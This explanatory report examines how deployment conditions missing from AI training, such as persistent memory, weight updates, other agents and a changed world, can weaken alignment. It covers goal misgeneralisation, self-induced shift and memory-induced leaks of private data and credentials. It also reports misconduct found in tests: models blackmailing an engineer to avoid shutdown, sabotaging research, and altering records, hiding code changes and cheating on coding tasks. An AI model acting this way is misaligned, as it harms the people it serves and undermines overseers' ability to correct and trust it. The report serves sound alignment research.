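# Deployment conditions missing from AI training: persistent memory, continual learning, other agents and a changed world

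## What training contains and what deployment adds

AI companies shape the behaviour of their models mostly before release. They train a model on many short, separate tasks. The model starts each task with nothing saved from earlier ones and receives a score at the end. After release, the same model may work for months as an assistant that keeps notes, exchanges messages with other AI systems and changes whenever its developer updates it. The world will also have changed since its training data ended. Researchers call a difference between the conditions of training and use a distribution shift. Such shifts matter for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, because much of the evidence that a model can be trusted comes from its behaviour in training and in tests that resemble training.

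### From text prediction to scored tasks

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and calculates a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. The calculation depends on billions of numbers called weights, written collectively as θ, which do not change when the model answers a question. The context, which is the text the model can read while it produces the next token, changes from moment to moment. It includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and whatever the model's tools have returned. A session is one stretch of work in a single context. When the session ends, the model loses everything it read there unless a person or program has saved it elsewhere.

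Developers set a model's weights in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token over an enormous body of text, and software adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. The model learns language this way, and knowledge of the world up to its training cutoff, the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and, increasingly, by reinforcement learning. They let the model act, score the result, and change the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

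An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out work in many steps. Agents learn in environments, which are simulated tasks with tools and a scoring rule. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, give the examples of fixing a bug in a code repository, building a table in a copy of a spreadsheet program, and finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing on an imitation of Airbnb. A grader, usually automatic, checks the outcome. One complete scored attempt is an episode, and the score is the reward. Alignment training can use the same kind of environments and scoring, with a grader that rewards an honest report or a refusal to help with something dangerous.

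### Why developers keep episodes apart

Much of the answer lies in how the scores turn into changes of the weights. Algorithms such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization) compare several attempts at the same task. In the simplest form, if G attempts earn rewards r₁ to r_G, attempt i receives the value

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G) / G

and training makes the steps of that attempt more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose two attempts out of eight succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight succeed, or all eight fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing. Several of the people whom Barber and Denain interviewed therefore wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2 or 3 percent of the time.

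The comparison is fair only if all eight attempts started from the same state. If one had inherited a useful note from last week's work, its success would be weak evidence about its own steps. Credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve the reward, is hard within one episode and harder when a note from the third task helps in the thirtieth. Starting each attempt clean removes this added difficulty. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents, every attempt runs in a fresh sandbox (an isolated virtual computer), and a program then checks the final state.

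Resetting agents before each task can also hide exploits that they would otherwise carry from one task to the next. In *No Reset*, a study from Meta, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) had agents solve up to 40 programming tasks in a row while keeping what they learned along the way. In one pilot run, which the researchers excluded from their results, a faulty set-up left the correct solutions in the repository's hidden history. The agents found them during the early tasks and reached 100 percent success by the third. The exploit never appeared when each task began afresh, because every reset erased the discovery.

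Separate episodes can also run at the same time. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the sandbox system of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which fits up to 3,200 containers on one machine because each sandbox is idle much of the time while the model produces its next action. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports more than 80 million attempts across twelve training jobs. Such volumes would be much harder to reach if episodes had to run one after another. The tasks in a long sequence do have to run in order, with a history that grows at every step, and Froger and colleagues judged training on full sequences of 20 to 50 tasks prohibitively expensive.

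Training is therefore stateless, meaning that nothing the model writes or learns in one episode is available to it in the next, except through the developer's changes to the weights. For a long time this was a good approximation of deployment. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, use "train-then-fix" for the wider habit of training a system and then leaving it unchanged. They point to AlphaGo, which defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol with a fixed policy, in a game whose rules were also fixed. They argue that the approximation fails once a system stays in use for long periods in a world too complex for any training phase to capture, and that such systems should go on learning. Continual learning brings risks of its own, and one can doubt that it is the right solution while still accepting their account of the problem.

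### Four things that move

*EvoMemBench* (2026), a benchmark for agent memory, has a compact notation for an agent at work. At each step the agent picks an action a according to

a ~ π(· | h, o, m)

where h is the history of the current episode, o is what the agent observes now, and m is its memory. After the action, the agent receives feedback y, and an update rule U produces the next memory, m′ = U(m, o, a, y). The weights θ determine π, the agent's way of choosing. Other agents, and the state of the world w, come in through o and y, since they affect what the agent sees and what happens when it acts.

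That leaves four variables: the memory m, the weights θ, the other agents, and the world w. In stateless single-agent training, m is empty at the start of every episode. The weights θ change only when the developer updates them. There are no other agents, and w is a simulation that resets to its starting point each episode.

Suppose a firm of forty people installs an AI office assistant in January. Its first day is much like a training episode. It has no saved notes, and its weights are the ones the developer tested and released. It deals with one person, the office manager, who asks it to sort an inbox and book a room. The programs it uses look much as they did in its training data.

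By June it has several hundred notes. These are its persistent memory, the text or records that an agent stores in one session and reads in later ones. In February it noted that invoices from a certain supplier need no second signature. The finance manager had said so in a week when her deputy was ill, but the note leaves out that reason. Programs can also be memory. In one run by Froger and colleagues, an agent wrote a contact-fetching script that stopped at 130 records. Because the script stayed on disk, it was reused in later tasks with the same limit.

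The assistant's weights have changed twice since January, because the developer released new models and the firm's subscription switched to them. Most providers release a new model every few months, but some update much faster. Behdin and colleagues describe Cursor Tab, a system that suggests code to programmers and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developer trains it on users' reactions in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. Continual learning is the general term for lasting change in an agent during deployment, whether through its weights, memory or tools. A person can read the notes an agent keeps in a file, but a weight update changes billions of numbers that have no plain meaning.

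In January the assistant dealt only with people, but now the supplier's ordering agent writes to it about delivery dates. The ordering agent is a peer agent, neither the assistant's tool nor its principal (the party the assistant acts for), and it may have goals of its own. The assistant also passes travel bookings to a subagent, an agent that takes its task from another agent. At the end of each month, the assistant and a bookkeeping agent work on the accounts together as an agent team.

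In the world around the assistant, the tax rate has gone up, the accounting program has a new layout, and the finance manager has left. The assistant has also caused some changes itself. Its first hundred draft letters were fine, so the staff stopped reading drafts before sending them and now check its work less than they did in January. A change caused by a system's own earlier actions is called a self-induced shift. Behdin and colleagues list this kind of change alongside changes from outside, changes in what people want from the system, and novelty.

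The four variables also affect each other. The February note about signatures was written by a model that the developer has since replaced and relies on the word of a manager who has left, yet it may decide how the assistant answers a payment request from the supplier's agent. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues explain how such changes affect testing. They use z for the state of everything inside the system that can change, including memories and weights, and write the probability of an output given the input x as p(· | z, x). In a frozen system z never changes, so a test at release also describes the system that every user meets later. Once z changes, the same request can get a different answer in June, and two copies of one model at two firms behave increasingly differently.

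### The behaviours at stake

Pacchiardi and colleagues separate a system's capabilities, what it can do, from its propensities, what it tends to do, and they count honesty and patterns of refusal among the latter. An alignment property is a propensity of this sort that developers use alignment training to instil. Six months of use could make the office assistant quicker at invoices and less honest about them, so capability scores are a poor guide to whether these properties hold. Seven of them bear on long deployment, and the assistant can supply an example of each:

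- Honesty: it reports that two accounts do not match, and does not invent a figure that makes them balance.
- Keeping to instructions and limits: with permission to spend up to €200, it asks before placing an order for €210.
- Confidentiality: a salary it saw while preparing the payroll does not turn up in its answer to a colleague's question about the budget.
- Avoiding harm: it declines to help a manager backdate a fire-safety certificate.
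- Taking responsibility for outcomes: having sent a client the wrong delivery date, it corrects the mistake without waiting for a complaint.
- Accepting human correction: when the office manager stops a task, it stops, and does not look for another way to finish.
- Stability of goals: in June it still works for the purposes that the staff give it, and has not come to treat an empty inbox as an end in itself because an old note praised one.

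Short episodes suit some of these far better than others. A grader can check whether an agent keeps to a spending limit in a ten-minute task. Confidentiality is harder to check because the agent has to learn something in one setting and be tempted to reveal it in another. Responsibility for outcomes often concerns consequences that arrive after the grader has given its score. Goal stability over six months is close to meaningless in an episode that starts with no history and ends the same afternoon.

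### How common these conditions are

Memory is now a standard feature of the main consumer products. ChatGPT has had a form of it since April 2024, when it could save short facts on request. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a new version in June 2026, mentions hundreds of millions of users, spans of several years, and memories that go stale, such as a system that still places a user in Singapore after the trip is over. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that memory can draw on past chats, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) reported that Anthropic extended memory in its Claude chatbot to free users in March 2026. It is now on by default for individual accounts, though not for organisations, and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that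 Claude shares it with Cowork, the company's agent for office tasks, when Cowork runs in the cloud.

Agents that run on a user's own computer tend to keep memory in ordinary files. One example is OpenClaw, an open-source program that turns a language model into a personal agent. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes one file for the user's preferences and another for lasting facts and decisions, and the agent loads both at the start of a session. The agent also keeps a dated file of notes for each day, and a background process moves selected material from these notes into the file of lasting facts and decisions. What the agent reads in later sessions therefore depends partly on what it wrote earlier and on a selection that a person may never have checked.

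Work in teams is newer, and the teams have grown quickly. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents work on a shared codebase, and over nearly 2,000 sessions they produced a 100,000-line compiler. Anthropic published a far larger case in November 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026), in which 1,000 agents produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. One agent led and 999 helped. Each had its own virtual machine, and they coordinated through a shared database where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. They finished in 28.7 hours. An earlier proof, by dozens of agents under a researcher's direction, had taken 11 days, although the new team started with 47 proved lemmas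 from that effort. Martin and colleagues call the run a toy experiment, and ordinary offices don't have a thousand agents, but a team with a lead, helpers and shared notes that any of them may act on needs only three agents and a database.

Training is no longer wholly stateless or single-agent. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) trains agents to keep files that remain when their context is replaced, though each episode still starts with a fresh workspace, and *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains on episodes with several agents. The question for any given model is therefore how good its coverage is, meaning how far its training included the kinds of situation it meets in deployment. Published work suggests that coverage of long deployments is still thin. *Connect the Dots* (2026) identifies the lack of dedicated training for lifelong agents as a notable gap. The method that Froger and colleagues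 propose to help close it gives the agent a history of about 100,000 tokens and then six more tasks, which is far short of the multi-year spans that OpenAI describes. Commercial developers may well do more in private. Barber and Denain found that the market in training environments is largely closed to outsiders, so for most deployed models nobody outside the company can say how much of what the office assistant meets in June was covered in training.

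## Why good behaviour in training may not carry over to uncovered situations

When outsiders cannot see what a model's training covered, and even the developer covered only part of what the office assistant meets in June, trust in the assistant has to rest on an inference. This is the training-based argument, and it has the following steps:

1. The developer rewarded the model for behaviour B in a set of environments E, and by the end of training the model showed B there.
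2. Either (a) deployment resembles E, or (b) the model learned B in a form that extends beyond E.
3. So the model will show B in deployment.

Suppose B is asking before going over a spending limit. Premise 2a holds if the firm's purchases look like the ones in training. Premise 2b holds if the model learned something more general, for example that a limit applies until the person who set it changes it.

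Developers and researchers argue in roughly this way. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It makes separate claims that training succeeded, that the system's error rate will stay within a set bound during deployment, and that the use is low-stakes enough to tolerate errors at that rate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines expectations based on earlier models and training incentives with an assessment of the finished model's alignment.

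Persistent memory weakens premise 2a because the assistant now reads the February note about signatures alongside a payment request, and no training episode began with such a note. Other agents also weaken it, since the supplier's ordering agent may write things that no simulated user wrote. A changed world weakens it too and can change what B requires. For example, an honest answer about the tax rate in January would be false in June. Weight updates break the link between premise 1 and the conclusion because, as Chan notes in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, alignment by reinforcement learning assumes a static model. A model whose weights have changed would need testing again. For the other three shifts, a developer who gives up 2a can still rely on 2b, and much of the argument then depends on it.

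### What coverage leaves open

Let u be the share of deployment situations that training did not cover, and let ε stand for the rate at which the model fails to show B. Then

failure = (1 − u) · ε_covered + u · ε_uncovered

Suppose u, the share of situations not covered in training, is 20 percent, and the model fails in 0.1 percent of covered situations. If it handles every uncovered situation correctly, its total failure rate is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08 percent. If it fails in 5 percent of uncovered situations, the total rises to 1.08 percent. If it fails in all of them, the total is 20.08 percent, about 250 times as high as when it fails in none.

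Perfect behaviour in covered situations would lower any of these totals by only 0.08 points. Halving u to 10 percent would lower the worst case to 10.09 percent, but the range would still be wide. The total depends almost entirely on ε_uncovered, which tests that resemble training do not measure. The worst failures may also be the hardest to find in advance. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that ambitious misbehaviour may be rare and may appear only once a model is clearly working in the real world, with more computing power and more freedom to act, in which case an audit before release would miss it.

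Small failure rates also add up over many sessions. If each session has an independent 0.1 percent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in n sessions is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 63 percent for 1,000 sessions. At twenty sessions a day, the office assistant reaches 1,000 sessions in ten working weeks.

The assumption that failures are independent is doubtful, because copies of a model share the same weights and the sessions of one assistant share the same notes. Suppose that one firm in ten has a combination of notes and software that makes the assistant fail in 1 percent of sessions, while the other nine never see a failure. The average failure rate is still 0.1 percent. But the chance that a given firm sees any failure in 1,000 sessions drops from 63 percent under independence to about 10 percent, and an affected firm sees about ten failures instead of one. A trial in five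 firms would miss the problem 59 percent of the time because none of the five would be affected. Correlation also weakens the claim that a low error rate is tolerable, since a firm can cope with scattered mistakes in its invoices more easily than with the same mistake in every invoice from one supplier.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

The classic experiment on how ε_uncovered can be high despite successful training is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which used small neural networks that played arcade games. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earned 10 points and nothing else earned any. In training, it was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random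 places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

This is called goal misgeneralisation. An agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Going right and getting the coin had earned identical rewards, so the reward didn't favour either goal, and going right was probably easier to learn.

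CoinRun levels are generated by a program and vary a great deal, but the coin's position did not vary. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels, the agent did far better. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. A small amount of added variation can therefore help a lot, provided that the developer knows what to vary. Some unintended goals are harder to expose this way. For example, an agent that seeks a high score behaves as intended on any task that is scored correctly, however much the tasks vary.

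Stateless training may contain coincidences like the coin being by the wall. If every instruction in an episode is current and comes from someone entitled to give it, a model earns the same reward for following whatever instructions are in its context as for doing what those people now want. The two behaviours differ when the model reads the February note, because the exception recorded there has ended. It is an open question whether a given model has learned the cruder rule of following whatever instructions are in its context, but this kind of training would not have corrected it.

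In practice, a model can fail every time in situations its training did not cover, as Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) showed in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They fine-tuned a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Alice answered correctly when the question carried the label A and refused when it carried the label B, and Bob did the opposite. At first the model adopted each character about half the time. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on A-labelled questions only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40 to 63 percent, while accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 40 percent to zero.

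Their explanation treats the model as a weighted mixture of ways of behaving,

π(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + … + w_Nπ_N(y | x)

where x is the prompt, y the response and the w's are the weights of the mixture. Training raises the weight of whichever component earns the most on the training tasks, whatever that component does elsewhere. The researchers planted the two characters on purpose, so the result says nothing about how often ordinary models contain anything similar. It does rule out the comfortable assumption that more training on covered situations can only help in uncovered ones.

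Most real cases presumably lie between CoinRun's fix and Alice's refusals, and some evidence suggests that they follow a pattern. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a given shape and colour in mazes, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then offered each agent pairs of objects in 276 new environments. By giving each object a single score per agent, they could predict with about 90 percent accuracy which object of an unseen pair that agent would choose more often. The agents thus had consistent preferences about choices they had never faced in training, and features rewarded in the first stage still had some influence after the second. Brown and Young could predict much of this from the training history. Nobody has yet shown the same for a large language model,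 whose training history is much longer and whose possible goals are not limited to shapes and colours.

### Shifts that a system causes itself

So far u has been a fixed number, but a system's own behaviour can change it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied self-induced shift, in which a system changes the distribution of its own inputs. Their example of a shift with an outside cause is a program that predicts car crashes, trained on summer data and then used in snow. The snow comes whether or not anyone uses the program, so a developer can collect winter data beforehand. A self-induced shift depends on the deployed system, so data collected before release cannot fully capture it.

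A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by improving its predictions or by changing its readers until they are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues simulated such a service. Each article shown increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers shown articles that did not suit their interests came back less often. They compared ordinary training with a version that ran 20 recommenders in parallel and regularly replaced the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. This selection made accuracy rise faster, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further, even though both versions used the same scoring method. Some drift was built into the simulation, but selection acted over a longer period than ordinary training, so it rewarded recommenders for changes they had already made to their readers.

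Resetting the environment after every episode normally prevents this incentive, because changes made in one episode can't raise the score in a later one. Krueger and colleagues tried a related safeguard, moving each learner between copies of the environment so that it would not benefit from its own earlier effects. This worked in their two simplest tests but failed in the news simulation.

Self-induced shifts can be harmless or welcome. A good collision alarm, for example, prevents the collisions it warns about. These shifts can also happen without an incentive. The office assistant led the staff to stop reading its drafts, although nobody rewarded it for doing so.

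### How far alignment training has carried

Premise 2b has better support than these failures might suggest. The most direct evidence comes from a gap in the coverage of Anthropic's safety training. In 2025 Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in fictional tests where they acted as company agents and faced shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced this largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat without tool use. They then tried several ways of closing the gap and measured average misbehaviour across three tests: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

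Training on about 10,000 examples in which the model resisted temptations very similar to those in the tests lowered its failure rate only from 22 to 15 percent. Adding explanations of the ethical reasons for resisting lowered the rate to about 3 percent, and a larger set of such examples, about 85 million tokens, lowered it to about 1 percent. A set of 3 million tokens, containing only conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and asked for advice, worked equally well although it resembled the tests much less. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios close to the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A low failure rate on a test is therefore better evidence of good behaviour in other situations if the training data did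 not resemble the test.

Teaching a model the reasons for a behaviour can shape how it generalises to new situations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on different documents. One copy's documents explained a preference for certain cheeses by affordability, and the other's by loyalty to America. The researchers then trained both copies on the same examples of cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper goods in areas such as fashion and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions. The examples were compatible with either value, much as the reward in CoinRun was compatible with either goal, and the documents determined which value each copy learned. In the tests of company agents, the same method cut misbehaviour from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in another, even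 though the training examples that followed the documents were simple one-question conversations.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, tested training for broad traits with reinforcement learning. They replaced 5 percent of a model's training data with realistic conversations scored for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one trained with the same computing power on 44 of 53 outside evaluations and significantly worse on three. Its average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Training on conversations about health alone improved results on 17 of 19 evaluations on other subjects. The same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness produced no significant gain, so the subject matter cannot explain the result. But ε_uncovered can still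 be high after it has fallen. On a test that tempts models to cheat at impossible coding tasks, health-only training raised the score from 0.136 to 0.400, where higher means less cheating.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, found that training a model on documents about AI behaviour had limited effects. The researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose well, another on documents about systems that choose badly, and a third on neither. All three were then trained in mathematics, coding and reasoning. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. On most chat tests the good and bad documents led to similar scores, and on agent tasks the average scores of all three copies were statistically indistinguishable. The experiment deliberately left out safety training,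 and Li and colleagues had found that documents alone achieve far less than documents followed by examples. This may partly explain why the results differ from Anthropic's, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues cut blackmail from 65 to 19 percent with documents and stories followed only by generic chat training.

Other results are mixed. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) found that teaching a cautious character generalised better than training directly on the test's format in two of four models. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found that character training slowed but did not prevent bad behaviour that later training rewarded, and that giving reasons for the rules made little difference.

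Developers also have trouble predicting which behaviours a given piece of training will affect. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on 49 values, one at a time, and measured how far each model then acted on 66 values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values had a correlation of only 0.05 with the spillover from one to the other. Comparing the models' internal activity raised the correlation to 0.45, which is useful but too weak for reliable prediction. For now, developers mostly discover what their training doesn't cover by searching for failures. After the progress on blackmail, Anthropic published a wider search through simulated deployments, which found agents that altered records, hid a change to code and mislabelled a transcript.

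## How ordinary memories make an agent less careful over time

Safety tests of agents with memory usually check one task at a time, and many include an attacker. The office assistant's notes come from everyday work, and nobody is trying to mislead it. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested agents under such conditions, with no planted instructions in memory. They found that ordinary notes alone can make an agent less safe, and that the effect tends to grow as the notes accumulate.

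### The memory loop

Many agents keep their memories in a database and search it for each new request. In such a retrieval system, the February note about signatures would pass through five steps:

1. Write. The finance manager says that invoices from one supplier need no second signature, and the software saves the exchange.
2. Summarise. A language model shortens the exchange to a line, and the deputy's illness drops out. Some systems skip this step and keep the original words.
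3. Store. The software files the line together with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts on similar subjects have similar embeddings.
4. Retrieve. A payment request arrives in June. The software compares its embedding with the stored ones and copies the closest matches into the model's context.
5. Act. The model reads the request and the retrieved notes together and answers. The software may then save this exchange too, and the loop starts again.

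Step 4 selects notes by similarity of subject. Unless the designer adds a check, it can select notes that are no longer true or that the person asking is not entitled to see.

Agents like OpenClaw keep their notes in plain files. When an agent loads a file, the whole file enters the context, including notes unrelated to the task, because no software selects notes by subject.

Either way, the agent can later retrieve a passing remark as if it were an established fact. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call such memories "silently authoritative". Stateless training gives a model little practice in doubting them. An agent with a long memory must also learn when not to use what it remembers. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents correctly choose to ignore a memory, limit how far it applies, update it or use it.

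### Why counting violations is not enough

Counting an agent's mistakes over months can't by itself show that memory made it less careful, because its tasks may also have become harder. Al-Tawaha and colleagues had an agent with memory work through 1,867 emails from January 2000 to August 2001, taken from a mailbox at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Another language model checked for violations, such as leaked private information or promises that the agent had no authority to make. The number of violations rose steeply, but it also rose for an agent with no memory. As Enron approached its collapse, the volume of email surged and the topics grew more sensitive, so the later emails were harder to answer safely.

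The researchers therefore kept the test requests the same and varied only the memory. They replayed the first ℓ interactions of a stream of emails to an agent and took a snapshot of the resulting memory. Then they gave the agent 40 test requests, called probes, in read-only mode, so that neither the probes nor the answers entered the memory. They repeated this with snapshots taken every 200 interactions.

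Each probe also ran a second time on the same model, with the same settings but no memory. A violation counted as memory-induced only if the judge found the answer with memory unsafe and the answer without memory safe, and if the unsafe content matched something in the retrieved notes. Write U_a(x, ℓ) = 1 when all of this holds for probe x, memory design a and ℓ past interactions, and 0 otherwise. The memory-induced violation rate is the average over the set of probes T:

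q_a(ℓ) = (1 / |T|) · Σ U_a(x, ℓ), summed over all x in T

With 40 probes, 12 memory-induced violations give a rate of 0.3.

One case from a simulated university registrar's office illustrates the need for the second run. A student reported an A− and asked the agent to confirm that a course waiver was now approved. The agent with memory confirmed it and claimed to have updated the student's records, which was beyond its authority. Without memory it did the same, so memory was not the cause. (The judge missed the second violation and blamed memory, but a human reviewer caught the error.)

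The researchers drew some probes at random from harmless requests. For a harder set, they picked harmless requests on which at least one memory design had failed in a pilot run. Failure rates on the harder set measure how risk changes as memory grows, but they don't predict how often a firm's own assistant will fail, because the researchers chose requests that tend to cause failures. Failure rates on the random set were lower but also rose as memory grew.

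### Results in three offices

Two of the three office scenarios were synthetic. One was a medical practice with about 4,000 interactions and 13 overlapping patient histories, and the other was the registrar's office, with another 4,000 interactions over six semesters. The third scenario used mailboxes of individual Enron employees. In each, Al-Tawaha and colleagues compared eight memory designs:

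| Design | What it keeps | What it brings back |
|---|---|---|
| Full Memory | Everything, word for word | Everything, in order |
| Short-Term Memory | Only the latest items, word for word | The most recent items |
| Long-Term Memory | Everything, word for word | The items closest in meaning, whatever their age |
| Generative Agents | Original notes and reflections on them | A mix of recent, important and similar items |
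| MemoryBank | Summaries of periods, in place of the originals | Similar summaries |
| Self-Controlled Memory | Each item and a summary of it | Similar items, often as summaries |
| MemGPT | Several tiers, with repeated summarising | Similar items, tier by tier |
| MemTree | A tree whose upper levels summarise the lower ones | Items on the branches closest in meaning |

In the two synthetic offices, the violation rates of MemTree, Self-Controlled Memory, Generative Agents and Long-Term Memory rose with exposure, reaching about 0.3 to 0.5. Short-Term Memory's rate stayed roughly flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2. On the Enron mailboxes the rates were lower, around 0.05 to 0.15, but they also rose, and the designs ranked in the same order. Shuffling the interactions before building the memory lowered MemTree's rate a good deal, but the upward trend remained, so the accumulated content mattered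 more than its order.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues link steep increases to searching the whole past by meaning and to bringing back summaries. The first link is plausible and fits the flat result for Short-Term Memory. The second is weaker because Long-Term Memory never summarises and still showed a steep increase, and Generative Agents, one of their two examples, brings back summaries only occasionally by their own measure.

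The measured violation rates are too high. Human annotators checked the judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5 (an older model), on 855 pairs of answers. It caught every memory-induced violation, but only 81 of the 161 it reported were real. For the registrar's office, only 29 percent were real, so a measured rate of 0.4 there might be closer to 0.12.

The researchers argue that such errors raise the rate equally at every checkpoint and so cannot create a rising trend. In their own data, however, the judge wrongly flagged about 5 percent of safe answers written without memory (35 of 772) and about 17 percent of those written with memory (112 of 678). If memory makes the judge err more often, a larger memory might increase the errors further and so contribute to a rising trend.

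### How a harmless note causes a violation

In the office scenarios, the most intuitive failure is leakage between contexts. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe a medical assistant that stores notes on one patient's diabetes treatment and her family's heart disease. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication. The notes on the first patient closely match the question, so the software retrieves them and the agent includes them in its reply. This happens without any step of the loop malfunctioning. In another case, a committee of outside creditors asked about the state of a portfolio, and the agent gave them an internal count of 85,088 active transactions.

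A stale fact can also override a correction. In one email thread, someone asked the agent to confirm an address and included a corrected ZIP code in the same message, but the agent replied with the old code from earlier correspondence. The registrar's agent told a student that she needed 29 more credits "after spring 2024", repeating a figure from a year-old audit.

Summaries can overstate their sources. In one example, two emails set severance payments of £15,000 for one employee and £25,000 for another. The summarising step turned them into "Severance payments of £15K-£25K for European staff", which looks like a policy rather than two individual decisions. The agent had only this summary when a third employee asked what to expect, and it promised £20,000, a figure that appears in neither email.

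These cases involve confidentiality, honesty and keeping to limits, and the agent did not need a new goal to fail in them. A memory-induced violation is defined as one that the same model avoided when its memory was empty, so a test on the assistant's first day would not have found it.

### Routine work that makes secrets look ordinary

In a second experiment, the risk came from a note that the agent had written for itself. The experiment used OpenClaw and a similar platform called SecLaw, whose agents can read files and run commands on the user's computer. For example, a developer asks for a script that checks whether some services are running. The agent writes one and saves a note on how to use it. When the developer asks for the check in a later session, the agent follows its note and exposes passwords.

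The researchers put unique strings in the credential files, so they could search for them in the agent's answers, the files it wrote and the log of its tool calls without needing a judge. In each of 20 probes, they kept the agent's own note fixed and varied only the amount of other material in memory, from nothing to 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens of routine exchanges with developers.

The tests covered seven combinations of model and platform, using Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4. With no added material, none of the seven leaked a credential. With 20,000 tokens of added material, they leaked a credential in 10 to 35 percent of probes. GPT-5.4 reached 10 percent on OpenClaw and 30 percent on SecLaw, so the model alone does not determine the risk. No agent ever pointed out that its actions were unsafe.

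This experiment is the better evidence that accumulation itself does harm, but it is small. Each rate comes from 20 probes, so a rate of 10 percent means two leaks. In two combinations, the rate fell slightly between 10,000 and 20,000 tokens. All four models now have more capable successors, whose rates may differ.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is dilution, in which safety instructions have less effect because they become a smaller part of what the model reads as the memory grows. The second is normalisation, in which many pages about configurations and environment variables make handling credentials seem routine. The experiment can't separate them because the added material was both long and full of such details. Testing equally long notes on an unrelated subject, such as a firm's holiday rota, would help show which matters more. The difference matters because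 repeating the safety instructions near the end of the context might counter dilution but would do less about normalisation.

### Reducing the effect

The simplest remedy is a short memory. Short-Term Memory had the flattest rates because old material could not come back. But it also loses much of the benefit of memory, since by June the assistant would have forgotten everything useful it learned in February.

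Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a detector that runs after the notes are retrieved and before the model answers. A memory-induced violation can only happen if the retrieved notes include something unsuitable, so the warning signs are already present by then. The detector extracts the people and attributes mentioned in the request and in each note, and checks where they match and where the contexts conflict. It also uses the notes' age, similarity scores and number of sources. If it predicts a violation, the system can remove the suspect notes, answer without memory or send the case for verification.

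On requests kept out of its training, the detector caught 97.0 percent of the violations for the medical practice and 98.4 percent for the registrar's office. It did better than detectors that used American privacy rules for health and education. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, was much lower than its recall, the share of violations caught. The published scores imply a precision of roughly 54 percent for the medical practice and 40 percent for the registrar's office.

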